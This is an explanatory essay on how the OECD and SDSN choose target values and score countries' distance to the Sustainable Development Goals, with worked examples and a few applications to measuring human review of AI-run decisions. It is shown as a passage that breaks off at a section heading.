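# Distance-to-target scoring in Sustainable Development Goal dashboards, and what it suggests for scoring human influence over AI-run systems

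## What is distance-to-target scoring, and why do the goals leave target values to be chosen?

Distance-to-target scoring rates countries on a shared goal. Statisticians choose something they can measure, set the value that would count as full success, and calculate how far each country is from it. The best-known examples concern the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the aims for 2030 that the member states of the United Nations (UN) adopted in 2015. Two bodies publish such scores for the SDGs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, and the Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN) is a network of universities and research centres that works under the auspices of the UN Secretary-General. Many of the goals contain no number, so someone has to choose the value that counts as full success.

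### What governments agreed, and what they left out

In September 2015 all the UN's member states adopted the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, a plan for the next fifteen years. It has 17 broad goals, such as ending poverty or achieving gender equality. The goals are divided into 169 more specific written aims, called SDG targets. Target 1.1, for instance, is the first target under Goal 1.

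The Agenda did not include a list of things to measure. A group of experts, mostly from national statistical offices, later drew up a list of indicators, which are measured quantities for tracking the targets, such as the share of parliamentary seats that women hold. The UN General Assembly adopted the list in July 2017, and statisticians have revised it almost every year since. After the changes of March 2026, the UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators* has 251 entries, or 234 counting repeated indicators once. There is therefore an agreed list of what to measure, but to find the value a country should reach, one has to go back to the wording of the targets, which governments wrote very unevenly.

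Target 1.1 is an easy case because it implies a target value. Governments promised to eradicate extreme poverty, so the share of people below the poverty line should reach zero. But the line itself can change, because in the United Nations text extreme poverty is only "currently measured" as living on less than $1.25 a day. For SDSN's first draft index, Sachs, Schmidt-Traub and Durand-Delacre (2016), in *Preliminary Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) Index and Dashboard*, counted people below $1.90 a day. Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues (2026), in *The SDG Index and Dashboards*, count people below $3.00. Part of that rise only keeps up with prices. The aim is still zero, but the line determines who is counted as extremely poor.

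Target 1.2 has a different kind of number, a reduction relative to each country's starting point. Governments promised to cut by at least half the share of people living in poverty "in all its dimensions according to national definitions". A country that starts at 20 per cent has to reach 10, and one that starts at 8 per cent has to reach 4, so the country with less poverty gets the stricter target value. The text also gives no starting year, so two careful people could compute different target values for the same country without either making a mistake.

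In target 12.5, governments undertook to "substantially reduce waste generation" by 2030, without saying by how much. If a country goes from 500 kilograms of waste per person to 450, its government can call that substantial and a critic can disagree, and the text doesn't settle who is right. Governments also promised to "significantly reduce" deaths from disasters (target 11.5) and to "substantially reduce" corruption and bribery (target 16.5). In target 12.3, however, they did set a figure, promising to halve food waste per person at the retail and consumer levels.

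The OECD's *The Short and Winding Road to 2030*, published in 2022, lists the uneven precision of the targets among the key challenges of measuring the goals. Some targets call for "eradicating" a problem, such as extreme poverty, while others call only for "substantially reducing" one, such as waste. Governments knew about this unevenness when they adopted the Agenda, and in paragraph 57 they promised to collect better data, in particular for the targets without clear numbers.

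### From a promise to a score

The OECD's *The methodology behind measuring distance to the SDG targets* (2019) describes three steps, which are choosing an indicator, choosing a target value, and putting the gap between the country and the target value on a common scale. The target value, which the OECD calls the "end-value" and SDSN calls the "upper bound", is the number on the indicator that counts as full achievement. The OECD acknowledges that the decisions at every step affect the results.

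Even before anyone picks a target value, the choice of indicator narrows what governments promised. For target 1.2, the UN database held national poverty figures for too few OECD members (the study's minimum is 20 countries), so the OECD used its own series on relative income poverty, which doesn't cover poverty "in all its dimensions", as the target is worded. In SDSN's 2016 draft, Sachs and colleagues decided against using municipal waste per person for Goal 12, on consumption and production, because it takes no account of recycling. They used the share of wastewater that receives treatment instead, and conceded that it would fit equally well under the water goal. That may have been the best they could do with the data, but it is some way from what governments promised about waste.

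The last step, normalisation, converts measurements in different units to a common scale. Without it, kilograms of waste could not be added to seats in parliament, and nobody could say which of a country's problems is larger.

Women's seats in parliament make a simple case to work by hand. In target 5.5 governments promised women full participation and equal opportunities for leadership in political, economic and public life, with no percentage. SDSN takes the share of seats that women hold in the single or lower chamber and sets the target value at 50 per cent. It also needs a bottom for its scale, the lower bound, which scores 0. SDSN (2025) put that at 1.2 per cent. Suppose women hold 30 per cent of the seats in some country. The raw gap is 20 percentage points, and the score is the part of the road from the lower bound to the target value that the country has already covered:

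100 × (30 − 1.2) / (50 − 1.2) = 100 × 28.8 / 48.8 = 59

That leaves 41 points to go. A country where women hold 25.6 per cent of the seats scores 50. One where they hold 60 per cent scores 100, the same as a country at parity, because SDSN's *Methodology* (2026) gives full marks to anything beyond the target value. The OECD's last step instead divides the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely its member countries differ. With a target value of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 points (a figure invented to keep the sum easy), the country at 30 per cent would stand 2 units from the target.

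If SDSN had chosen 40 per cent as the target value, the country would score 74 instead of 59 with the same parliament.

SDSN (2026) keeps the 50 and labels it "SDG Target", which is a little generous, because the wording of target 5.5 covers equal opportunity to lead but not an equal number of seats. Fifty per cent is SDSN's interpretation of the target, though it is the obvious one and a better one is hard to think of.

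### The two dashboards

Both series began in 2016. The OECD's is *Measuring Distance to the SDG Targets*, which reached its fourth edition in 2022. The OECD has since moved the work to a website, the OECD SDG Hub, and now has data on 146 of the 169 targets, up from about 100 in 2017, according to its *Mind the SDG data gaps* (2025). The scores cover only OECD members, whose governments are the main readers. They are meant to help each government see its strengths and weaknesses, set priorities, and identify missing data. Statisticians in Denmark, Slovenia and the Netherlands, among others, have drawn on the reports for their national monitoring. The OECD's *Measuring distance to SDGs* reports that the OECD area as a whole has met or nearly met 28 of the 112 targets that can be measured.

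SDSN's SDG Index has a wider reach and is more public. It appears every year in the *Sustainable Development Report*, and *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (Sachs, Lafortune and colleagues, 2026) is the eleventh edition. Each country with enough data gets a score from 0 to 100 and a place in a ranking. Fuller and colleagues rank 169 countries in 2026, from Finland at 87.4 to South Sudan at 39.9. All 193 UN member states, including those not ranked, have a profile and a row in the accompanying dashboards, which show performance on each goal in traffic-light colours.

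Sachs and colleagues drafted the Index in 2016 because they expected that full data for the official indicators would take many years to arrive. In the meantime, they wanted a report card that would help countries mobilise people and choose where to act first. Their draft Index had no target values, though the accompanying dashboard used thresholds to assign its colours. Each country got a percentile rank on each of 39 indicators, with 100 for the best. Ranking avoids having to decide what is enough, but the leading country scores 100 even if it is nowhere near the goal, and no score moves if every country improves by the same amount. SDSN has since changed its method, and Fuller and colleagues now call the use of absolute targets for all countries a hallmark of the Index.

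The SDG Index is not a UN product, despite SDSN's link with the UN Secretary-General. Sachs and colleagues called it unofficial from the start, and SDSN still presents its report as a complement to the official indicators and to the voluntary national reviews, in which governments report on themselves. The UN makes its own yearly assessment, but the UN Statistics Division's *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026) concerns progress on the targets at the global level. Each government is responsible for monitoring within its own country.

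### Whose number is it?

In paragraph 55 of the 2030 Agenda, governments described the SDG targets as aspirational and global, and agreed that each government would set its own national targets, guided by the global level of ambition but taking national circumstances into account. Strictly, then, the Chilean government is entitled to fill in a missing target value for Chile. When the OECD or SDSN fills it in, the value is that organisation's own judgement. The judgement may be good, but no country has agreed to it by adopting the Agenda.

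There is a decent case for scoring every country against the same target values. If each country's score depended on its own national targets, a government could earn full marks by aiming low, and a comparison between two countries would mostly show which had set easier targets. Common target values avoid this problem but can hold countries to targets they never accepted. Some OECD members never subscribed to the UN targets for development aid, yet the 2019 study scores them on aid on the same scale as everyone else. The OECD did this to keep the method simple. It admits that treating all members alike has, in some ways, far-reaching implications, and it cautions readers against taking the results as a definitive assessment. SDSN is somewhat more flexible, at least outside the global ranking, and adjusts indicators and target values with local institutions in its regional and national editions.

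In 2019, 80 of the OECD's 132 indicators had no explicit target value in the Agenda. The OECD and SDSN mostly fill such gaps from three sources. A best-performer target is a level that the leading countries have already reached, such as the average of the top five. An expert threshold comes from science, a treaty or a specialist body. For example, the OECD took its limit of 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air from the World Health Organization. A universal floor is a minimum owed to every person, so the target value is 100 per cent access or zero deprivation. SDSN derives it from the Agenda's pledge to leave no one behind.

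Human influence over AI-run systems also lacks an agreed target value. In an AI-run system, which might be a benefits office or a market, AI makes or prepares most of the decisions. Human influence is people's ability to change what such a system does, through votes, purchases, work, appeal or direct command. People have good reason to ask whether that influence is too low, and an analyst could measure parts of it, such as the share of refused benefit claimants who get a person to review their case. If that share fell from 30 per cent to 10, influence would have fallen on this measure, but judging whether 10 per cent is too little would require a target value. The closest the Agenda comes to setting one is probably target 16.7, in which governments promised "responsive, inclusive, participatory and representative decision-making at all levels", but that target has no number either.

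## How does the OECD choose a target value and measure the distance to it?

OECD statisticians choose target values in a fixed order of preference, which *Measuring Distance to the SDG Targets 2019* (2019) applied to 132 indicators. They first used the number in the wording of the SDG target, if there was one. If not, they turned to other international agreements and to experts. If those gave no value either, they used the value from the leading OECD countries, but only for indicators where a higher value is plainly better or plainly worse. The remaining indicators got no target value.

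| Where the target value comes from | Example or rule | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| SDG wording, same value for every country | At most 12 newborn deaths per 1,000 live births | 47 |
| SDG wording, relative to the starting point | Half the share of people in poverty | 5 |
| Other agreement or experts, same value for every country | Less than 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air | 19 |
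| Other agreement or experts, relative to the starting point | Double the share of renewable energy in consumption | 2 |
| Leading OECD countries | The 90th percentile of members in 2010 | 36 |
| None, because there is no clear normative direction | No target value | 23 |

The numbers governments wrote into the SDG targets are not always demanding. For example, the limit on newborn deaths is a global figure, and the OECD average is already below it.

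Seven of the target values depend on where each country began, which can give a harder task to countries that started in a better position. This happens with halving poverty and with doubling the share of energy from renewables, a target that comes from the International Renewable Energy Agency. A country that gets 10 per cent of its energy from renewables has to reach 20 per cent, while one that gets 40 has to reach 80. A country above 50 per cent can't double its share at all.

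For the 36 indicators with best-performer targets, the OECD set the target at the 90th percentile, the value that only the top tenth of countries reach. With 36 members, that value lies between the fourth and fifth best, whether or not those countries are doing well enough. The OECD used 2010 figures, so the target stays fixed when the leading countries improve.

By the 2022 edition the rule was slightly different, at least for the share of prisoners who are unsentenced. The Agenda gives no figure for this share. The OECD argued that, exceptional cases aside, detention before sentencing is unnecessary, uses up the justice system's resources and is hard on the accused, so a lower share is better. It set the target value at 11 per cent, the level of the three members with the lowest shares in 2015. This is slightly stricter than using the top tenth.

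In the same edition the OECD also allowed some slack for measurement error. It often set the target value at 97 per cent where the ideal would be 100, and it set 3 per cent for the share of firms paying bribes, where the ideal would be zero. This seems sensible for surveys but is harder to defend for homicide, where the target value is 3 per 100,000 people instead of zero. Rich countries count homicides fairly well, and the rate in most members was already around 2.5, so a typical member gets full marks even though people are still being murdered there.

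The OECD leaves the 23 indicators without a normative direction out of the normalised results and reports only their average values, separately. Direction can be hard to settle. A rise in the number of detected victims of human trafficking, for example, may mean that there is more trafficking or that the police are better at finding it. In 2022 the OECD described this indicator as mainly informative and advised caution in reading it, but still set a target value of 3 per 100,000. Only Hungary, Norway and the Netherlands were above that. It seems possible that Norway and the Netherlands had high figures because their police are unusually attentive to trafficking.

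### Dividing the gap by the spread among peers

Once an indicator has a target value, the OECD calculates the standardised distance:

distance = (target value − country's value) / standard deviation among OECD countries

If lower values are better, the subtraction runs the other way round. A country that has reached the target value is at distance 0.

Three countries at 58, 60 and 62 per cent have a standard deviation of 2 points. Three countries at 30, 60 and 90 per cent have the same average but a standard deviation of 30 points, because they lie further apart.

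Suppose the target value is 88 and a country stands at 60, a gap of 28 points. If the standard deviation is 20, the distance is 28 / 20 = 1.4 units. If it is 10, the distance is 2.8 units. The country's own value is the same in both cases, but its measured distance doubles because the other countries' values are closer together.

The OECD does this so that one unit of distance counts equally on every indicator. It acknowledges that the method assumes its members are similar enough to compare this way. A standard deviation shows how unusual a gap is among a group of mostly rich countries, but it doesn't measure how much harm the gap does.

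In the 2022 edition, the OECD sorted distances into three colour bands. Light blue marks countries close to the target value (less than 0.5 units away), medium blue marks those 0.5 to 1.5 units away, and dark blue marks those far away (more than 1.5 units).

Two survey questions from that edition show this effect. Both have a target value of 97 per cent. For feeling safe when walking alone at night, the OECD counts a country as close to the target above 91 per cent and far from it below 78, which implies a standard deviation of about 13 points. For confidence in the courts, the cut-offs are 88 and 70, which implies about 18. A country where 72 per cent of people say yes to both would be 25 points short on each, but 1.9 standard deviations short on safety (dark blue) and 1.4 on the courts (medium blue). A minister who went by the colours would tackle safety first, only because OECD members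 differ less on safety than on confidence in the courts.

Missing data can also distort the spread. In 2019 the OECD had figures from all 36 members for only 59 of the 132 indicators, and for 26 indicators it had figures from fewer than 30. If the missing countries have unusual values, the standard deviation comes out too small and the other countries look further from the target than they should.

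In 2019 the OECD used the standard deviation from the latest available year, but by 2022 it was using the one from the year closest to 2015. This choice strongly affects comparisons over time. Suppose the country in the invented case improves from 60 to 67, while its peers become more alike and the standard deviation drops from 20 to 14. With the latest standard deviation, its distance rises from 1.4 to 21 / 14 = 1.5, so a country that has closed a quarter of its gap appears to have moved further from its target. With the standard deviation held at 20, the distance falls to 1.05. The drawback of holding it fixed is that the 2015 figure describes the members less and less well over time.

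Mexico is an extreme example. In the 2019 edition, about 1,300 people per 100,000 there needed treatment or other interventions for neglected tropical diseases, while nine in ten members had fewer than 2.6. Mexico's distance was 5.8 units. That is close to the highest possible score, because if 35 countries are at zero and one is not, the standard deviation is a sixth of that country's value, so its distance is 6 whatever the value is. If Mexico had cut its rate by nine-tenths, its distance would still have been almost 6 units with a newly calculated standard deviation, but about 0.6 with the old one.

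The OECD used the same indicator to test whether one extreme country distorts the results for the others. When it removed Mexico, the distance grew by more than 0.1 units only for Turkey, Israel and Australia. This is only partly reassuring, because most members had already reached the target value, so their distance would be zero whatever it was divided by. An indicator on which most countries had not yet reached the target would have been a better test.

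### Projecting the distance to 2030

Distance to a target describes one moment, but governments also want to know whether they are getting closer. In 2019 the OECD judged this with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the years with the order of the values. The correlation is 1 if every year is better than the one before and −1 if every year is worse. The OECD counted a statistically significant correlation (one that chance alone would seldom produce) as progress if it was above 0.20 and as movement away from the target if it was below −0.20. It classed everything else as "no consistent trend". On a 15-year average of economic growth, for example, Turkey was making progress (0.73), Greece was moving away (−0.97), and Japan had no consistent trend (−0.15).

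Ranks don't reflect the size of a change. A country that rises from 60.0 to 60.5 per cent over five years, increasing every year, has a rank correlation of 1, yet at that pace it would need 280 years to get from 60 to a target value of 88.

The 2022 edition therefore has a test that takes speed into account. The OECD's statisticians project each indicator to 2030 using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates many possible paths with some random variation. If more than 75 per cent of a country's paths reach the target value, the OECD colours the country green for that indicator. *Why and how measuring progress on the SDGs for OECD countries*, an abstract for a statistics congress, presents these projections as a new tool of that edition.

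The correlation is now used only for countries that fail the projection test. It separates those with a clear trend towards the target, which are yellow, from those that are standing still or moving away, which are red. The slowly improving country, which had a perfect score under the old test, would now be yellow.

The projections assume that each country continues at its recent pace. They leave out the pandemic and announced government policies that have not yet had their full effect. The OECD also needs at least three observations over five years to calculate a trend, and it does not have them for many indicators.

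### The 2022 results

The OECD could measure a distance for 112 of the 169 SDG targets. Taken together, its members had met 10 of these, were close to another 18, were far from 21 and fell in between on the other 63. The 10 they had met include the targets on extreme poverty, maternal mortality and access to energy. The largest distance is 3.59 units, for the genetic diversity of crops and farm animals, followed by tobacco control at 2.65 and malnutrition at 2.46. The malnutrition target also covers obesity, which helps explain why rich countries are far from it.

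According to the OECD, none of the 21 distant targets is on track, though for nine of them the data are insufficient to judge the trend. Of the other twelve, the OECD found no progress or movement away from the target for seven, and progress that was too slow for five.

A target can be "met" on average while some members fall short of it. Target 16.5, on corruption and bribery, is among the 10 met targets, with a distance of 0.00. The OECD had one series for it, the share of firms that had faced at least one request for a bribe, covering 20 countries. The target value is 3 per cent, but in Italy and Mexico the share was 10 per cent or more.

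The OECD does not seem to have published a fifth edition. Its list of related publications includes nothing in the series after April 2022, and its current page on the subject still gives the 2022 totals.

### Policies on paper and results in practice

Some of the good results come from indicators that record only whether a government has a certain policy. Most OECD members have already adopted most of these policies, so, as the OECD points out, the average distance is nil or very small for targets that rely on such indicators. Every member with data has met target 12.7, on sustainable public procurement, and target 16.10, on access to information and fundamental freedoms. Most have also met 11.a, on urban and regional planning, and 15.8, on invasive species.

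Target 16.10, the most striking of these, has two official indicators. One counts killings, kidnappings and torture of journalists, trade unionists and human rights advocates, but the OECD could not use it because the figures exist only for the world and its regions. The other records whether a country has adopted and implemented guarantees of public access to information, and all OECD members have. The average distance is therefore 0.00, but the score does not measure the protection of fundamental freedoms, which is half of what governments promised. It also does not measure how often officials refuse requests for information or how long people wait for an answer.

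Yes-or-no indicators also fit the formula badly. If yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and the target is 1, the standard deviation is at most about 0.5, which occurs when half the countries say yes. A country without the policy is therefore always at least about 2 units from the target, while a country with it is at zero. No country can score in between, even though a half-enforced law is presumably the most common situation.

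The results are very different for targets that concern how institutions work for people. Target 16.3, on the rule of law and equal access to justice, has an average distance of 2.33 units. The OECD measures it with the share of robbery victims who report the crime, the share of prisoners without a sentence and an index of civil justice. The target value for reporting is 97 per cent. Denmark comes closest with 77 per cent, and in 14 of the 22 countries with data, fewer than half of victims report the crime. Target 16.6, on effective, accountable and transparent institutions, has a distance of 2.26 units. The OECD measures it by people's confidence in the courts, and Norway is the only member close to the target value.

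Part of this contrast comes from the target values. The OECD's target is for 97 per cent of the population to have confidence in the courts, which even an excellent justice system seems unlikely to achieve, because courts disappoint at least one side in most disputes. With a standard deviation of 18 points, a distance of 2.26 means that about 56 per cent of people have confidence in the courts. If the OECD had set the target value at 80, the distance would be about 1.3 and the target would no longer be among the 21 distant ones. Confidence is also an opinion, and the OECD used it because it lacked comparable data for the two official indicators, on government budgets and on satisfaction with public services. So the figure of 2.26 probably overstates how badly institutions perform. The 0.00 for target 16.10 seems to me more misleading, because no amount of bad practice could raise it.

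The evidence is firmer on nature protection, because the OECD can compare laws with results in the same field. Members are on average 0.36 units from target 14.6, on harmful fishing subsidies, which the OECD measures by how far countries have put international rules against illegal fishing into practice. Yet the OECD reports that every member has loopholes in its rules and that illegal fishing continues. The distance to target 14.4, on ending overfishing, is 1.78 units. Similarly, 27 members had protected at least 17 per cent of their land by 2020, as target 15.1 requires, but biodiversity was still declining in more than two-thirds of member countries.

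*How to measure distance to SDG targets anywhere* (Cohen and Shinwell, OECD, 2020) sorts the SDG indicators into inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes. In a benefits office where AI prepares most of the decisions, money for human reviewers would be an input, a law giving claimants a right of appeal would be a process, the number of appeals reviewers hear would be an output, and the number of wrong refusals they reverse would be an outcome. Every country could pass the law and be at zero distance from the process target while hardly any claimants reached a human.

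Target 16.7, on participatory and representative decision-making, has a different gap between what it promises and what the OECD measures. The OECD calculates its distance, 1.85, from the shares of women and of people aged 45 or under in parliament and from a pilot index of diversity among central government staff. The parliamentary shares measure results, not just laws, and the index captures governments' efforts to diversify their workforce. But all of these measures concern who holds the posts, so they don't show whether even a parliament that mirrors the population exactly takes any notice of what people want.

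The OECD recommends that the framework that follows the SDGs after 2030 report policy instruments and ultimate outcomes separately. Its own averages by target and by goal still combine the two.

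## How does the SDG Index decide what earns a score of 100?

SDSN's statisticians also choose target values in a fixed order of preference, but the order differs from the OECD's. They use the number in the goals if there is one, as with zero poverty or universal school completion. If there is none, and the indicator concerns something nobody should have to go without, the target is that everyone has it. Next they look for a science-based target that must be met by 2030 or later, such as zero CO2 emissions by 2050 to keep warming within 1.5°C. For all other indicators they use the average of the five best-performing countries. SDSN publishes this order as a four-step decision tree with the 2026 edition.

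When the wording of the goals gives no number, the OECD turns to treaties and experts, while SDSN first tries the universal floor. Lafortune, Fuller and colleagues (2018) apply the floor to indicators including mobile phone coverage and wastewater treatment in *SDG Index and Dashboards*, the detailed account of the method. SDSN can therefore ask a country to treat all of its wastewater without showing that a specialist body recommends it or that other countries have managed it.

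Every indicator in the SDG Index has a target value, whereas the OECD left 23 without one in 2019. SDSN avoids such gaps by accepting only indicators that have a definable best performance. It also requires data for at least 80 per cent of the UN members with more than a million inhabitants. The index therefore excludes, before scoring, any aspect of a goal that has no clear best value or that few countries measure.

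### Where the target values come from

Lafortune and colleagues counted the sources of the target values in the 2018 edition. Only 12 per cent came from an explicit number in the goals. Another 44 per cent came from the average of the top performers, 19 per cent from universal floors, and 26 per cent from what they call technical optimums (the shares sum to 101 because of rounding). Their example of a technical optimum is zero imported CO2 emissions, which is the end of the scale, so many targets in this group probably reflect where the scale ends more than scientific evidence.

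In 2019, the OECD found numerical targets in the goals for 39 per cent of its indicators, about three times SDSN's share. Part of the difference comes from the choice of indicators. About 40 per cent of those in SDSN's 2018 edition were not on the official UN list, and governments are unlikely to have agreed on a target for an indicator they never discussed.

SDSN also replaced some targets that governments had agreed on. Its 2018 decision tree had five steps, and the extra one covered SDG targets that several countries had already surpassed. For those, SDSN used the average of the five best countries instead of the agreed number. The standard example is child mortality, where governments promised to reduce deaths before the age of five to at most 25 per 1,000 live births, and many countries were already well below that.

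The Sustainable Development Report's *Methods Summary and Data Tables* (2022) still included the extra step in the tree, but the 2026 version omits it. Read literally, the new tree would give 100 to a country with 25 child deaths per 1,000 births, because the goals set that number as the target. But SDSN still says it interprets the SDGs as "stretch targets", which fits the old practice better, so SDSN may only have shortened the description.

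Some SDG targets are relative to a country's starting point, such as cutting premature deaths from non-communicable diseases by a third. The OECD calculates a separate target value for each country in such cases. Lafortune and colleagues considered it impossible to turn these targets into one global value, so they used the average of the top five countries instead, or the top three for indicators that SDSN uses only for OECD members. A country's starting point therefore doesn't affect the value it needs to score 100.

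The mix of sources for the targets seems to have changed little in the following year. *JRC Statistical Audit of the Sustainable Development Goals Index and Dashboards* (Papadimitriou, Neves and Becker, 2019), a review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) at SDSN's invitation, lists a target value for each of the 85 indicators in the 2019 edition. Of these targets, 46 (54 per cent) are exactly 0 or 100. An average of five top-performing countries seldom equals exactly 0 or 100, so most of the 46 probably came from the other sources, which had supplied 57 per cent of targets in 2018.

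Each year SDSN invites public comments on its indicators and thresholds. It received 23 formal comments in 2018, 30 per cent of them from national governments. Fuller and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations commented in the 2026 consultation, about 20 of them national governments and federal agencies. A government can therefore object to a target value, but SDSN makes the decision. Readers can check individual values in *Sustainable Development Report 2019* (2019), which lists the thresholds and justifies each optimum, and in the 2026 data and codebook, which Sachs and colleagues offer free of charge.

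### The bottom of the scale

The earlier sum for women's seats in parliament was an example of what statisticians call min-max rescaling. In general form it is:

score = 100 × (country's value − lower bound) / (target value − lower bound)

The formula also works when lower values are better, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then both negative and the minus signs cancel. Countries that do worse than the lower bound score 0, and those that do better than the target score 100.

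The lower bound is the 2.5th percentile, which separates the worst 2.5 per cent of countries from the rest. If all 193 UN members have data, about five fall below it. SDSN cuts the scale off there because a single extreme value would otherwise push the other countries' scores together near the top.

In the 2018 data, for example, the highest homicide rate was 108.6 per 100,000 people. The lower bound, which scores 0, was 38, and the target value was 0.3. A country with a rate of 10 scored (38 − 10) / (38 − 0.3), or 74. If SDSN had used the highest rate as the lower bound, the same country would have scored 91. A country that cut its rate from 80 to 45 would have saved many lives and still scored 0.

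Papadimitriou and colleagues would have preferred to treat extreme values only on the indicators that need it. SDSN replied that applying one rule to every indicator makes the results easier to compare.

A score of 50 means a country is halfway from the lower bound to the target value. For life expectancy, the 2019 edition has a lower bound of 54 years and a target value of 83, so a country at 68.5 years scores 50.

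The bounds mostly stay the same from one edition to the next. Papadimitriou and colleagues say they don't change, but the upper bound for tuberculosis did. For a score of 100, a country could have no more than 3.6 new cases per 100,000 people in 2018 and none in 2019. The change lowers the score of a country with 10 cases by less than one point, because the lower bound is far away at 561 cases.

Fixed bounds can also mean that no country scores 100 on an indicator. For corruption, SDSN uses the Corruption Perceptions Index, in which the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International rates countries from 0 to 100, with higher ratings meaning less corruption. The target is 88.6, but the best country in the 2019 data was rated 88, so no country earned an SDG Index score of 100 for corruption that year.

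### Full marks and achievement are two different things

On the SDG Index, a country scores 100 only when it reaches the target value. The dashboards published with the Index count an indicator as achieved when the country reaches the green threshold, which is usually less demanding.

The country where women hold 30 per cent of parliamentary seats scores 59 and misses both standards, because the green threshold in the 2018 edition was 40 per cent. Two other indicators from the 2019 audit show how much the standards can differ.

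On corruption, the scale runs from 13 to 88.6. A country at 60 scores

100 × (60 − 13) / (88.6 − 13) = 100 × 47 / 75.6 = 62

Sixty was also the green threshold in 2018, so a country could count as having achieved this indicator with a score of 62.

For deaths before the age of five, the scale runs from 130.1 down to 2.6 per 1,000 live births. A country with exactly 25 deaths has done what governments promised, and its score is

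100 × (25 − 130.1) / (2.6 − 130.1) = 100 × 105.1 / 127.5 = 82

It needs to get down to 2.6 deaths, which only a handful of countries have managed, to earn the other 18 points.

Lafortune and colleagues use the same example to defend having both standards. If a country scored 100 once it reached 25 deaths, further progress would not raise its score, and a country with 20 deaths would score the same as one with 3. With the target value set at the best outcome, improvements count along the whole range. They consider this especially important for countries that have met the SDG number but still lag behind others.

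This is a good reason to set a target value stricter than the goals, but it doesn't explain why some green thresholds are more lenient. Governments promised to end hunger, but in 2018 a country was rated green on hunger if no more than 7.5 per cent of its people were undernourished. Such a country scores 82, the same as the one with 25 child deaths per 1,000 live births, but only the second has met the relevant goal. Even for extreme poverty, the green threshold was 2 per cent of the population.

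SDSN sets the green thresholds in consultation with experts and using statistical techniques, typically the mean and the standard deviation. Fuller and colleagues give the origin of four recent thresholds. One comes from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and limits a country to withdrawing 25 per cent of its available fresh water. In 2018, the green threshold for this indicator was also 25 per cent, but a score of 100 required 12.5 per cent, so their list probably shows green thresholds rather than the values that score 100.

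The last column of the table gives the score of a country exactly at the green threshold, calculated from the 2018 values.

| Indicator | Scores 0 at | Green threshold | Scores 100 at | Score at the green threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicides per 100,000 people | 38 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 97 |
| Deaths under five per 1,000 live births | 130.1 | 25 | 2.6 | 82 |
| Undernourished people (%) | 42.3 | 7.5 | 0 | 82 |
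| Women's seats in parliament (%) | 1.2 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Corruption Perceptions Index | 13 | 60 | 88.6 | 62 |
| Wastewater that receives treatment (%) | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Cereal yield (tonnes per hectare) | 0.6 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 24 |

A country at the green threshold on all seven would have achieved every one, but its average score would be 68. The same score can also get different colours. A cereal yield that scores 24 is green, while a homicide rate of 3 per 100,000 scores 93 and was orange in 2018. The OECD's 2022 edition counts that homicide rate as meeting the target.

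SDSN now accurately describes the overall score as a percentage towards optimal performance. In 2018 Lafortune and colleagues also called it the percentage of achievement, which is misleading because a country can achieve an indicator by SDSN's own definition and still score far below 100.

A goal's dashboard colour depends on the two indicators on which the country does worst, so that a good average cannot hide a serious failure. In the 2018 method, SDSN puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 3, where 1 is the boundary between red and orange and 2 is the green threshold, and then averages the two worst. Suppose a country's two worst indicators for the gender equality goal are women's share of seats in parliament, at 35 per cent, and women's labour force participation, at 80 per cent of the men's rate. The first scores 1.75, which is yellow, and the second 2.33, which is green. Their average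 of 2.04 would be green, but a goal is green only if both indicators are, so this one is yellow. A goal is red only if both indicators are red.

### Trend arrows

SDSN adds an arrow to each indicator to show whether a country is improving fast enough. It calculates the yearly improvement that would have taken the country from its 2015 value to the green threshold by 2030, then compares this with the country's average yearly improvement since 2015. The 2026 edition uses the years from 2015 to 2025.

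| Arrow | What the country has done since 2015 |
|---|---|
| Green | Improved fast enough to reach the green threshold by 2030, or already passed it |
| Yellow | Improved at more than half the required rate, but not fast enough |
| Orange | Stood still, or improved at less than half the required rate |
| Red | Moved in the wrong direction |

Suppose women held 20 per cent of the seats in a parliament in 2015 and hold 30 per cent in 2025. With the green threshold at 40 per cent, the country needed to gain 20 percentage points in the 15 years to 2030, or 1.33 a year. It gained 1 a year, which is 75 per cent of the required rate, so its arrow is yellow. If the share had risen only to 26 per cent by 2025, the country would have gained 0.6 points a year, or 45 per cent of the required rate, and the arrow would be orange.

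The yellow arrow makes this country's prospects look rather better than they are. The country has five years left to gain another 10 points, so it needs 2 points a year, twice its pace so far. The arrow doesn't reflect this increase in the required rate because SDSN compares the country's progress with the rate it needed from 2015.

A country that has passed the green threshold but has declined since 2015 gets an orange arrow because, according to SDSN, it may drop below the threshold if the decline continues. If women's share of seats fell from 46 to 43 per cent, for example, the country would still be green on this indicator but would get an orange arrow. The 2022 Sustainable Development Report defined the green arrow to include any country that had already passed the threshold.

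The rule on declines would be useful wherever people start with a lot of influence and may lose it. Suppose a dashboard tracked the share of refused benefit claimants who get a human review, with a green threshold of 40 per cent. If the share fell from 60 to 45 per cent as an office automated its decisions, the colour would stay green, and only the orange arrow would warn of the decline.

The trend arrow would be less useful against a sudden loss. SDSN measures the trend over the whole period since 2015 to capture lasting changes rather than temporary ones, and it acknowledges that a country can be on track despite a fall in the past year. If the share of reviewed cases had risen from 30 per cent in 2015 to 70 in 2023 and then dropped to 55 by 2025, the arrow would be green despite two years of rapid loss. An office can automate its decisions in less time than that.

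For the world as a whole, SDSN uses a stricter test. It calculates a population-weighted average for all UN members and counts an indicator as on track only if it has improved both since 2015 and in the most recent year with data. The same test would detect the sudden drop in reviewed cases.

A goal's arrow combines the trends of the indicators that have enough data over time, while its colour depends on its two worst indicators, so a goal can be red and improving.

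Lafortune and colleagues also tried measuring trends against the value that scores 100. The results were harsher, and they rejected the idea because their method defines achievement as reaching the green threshold. The OECD's projections use only one standard, which is whether each country will reach the target value itself.

### The 2026 results

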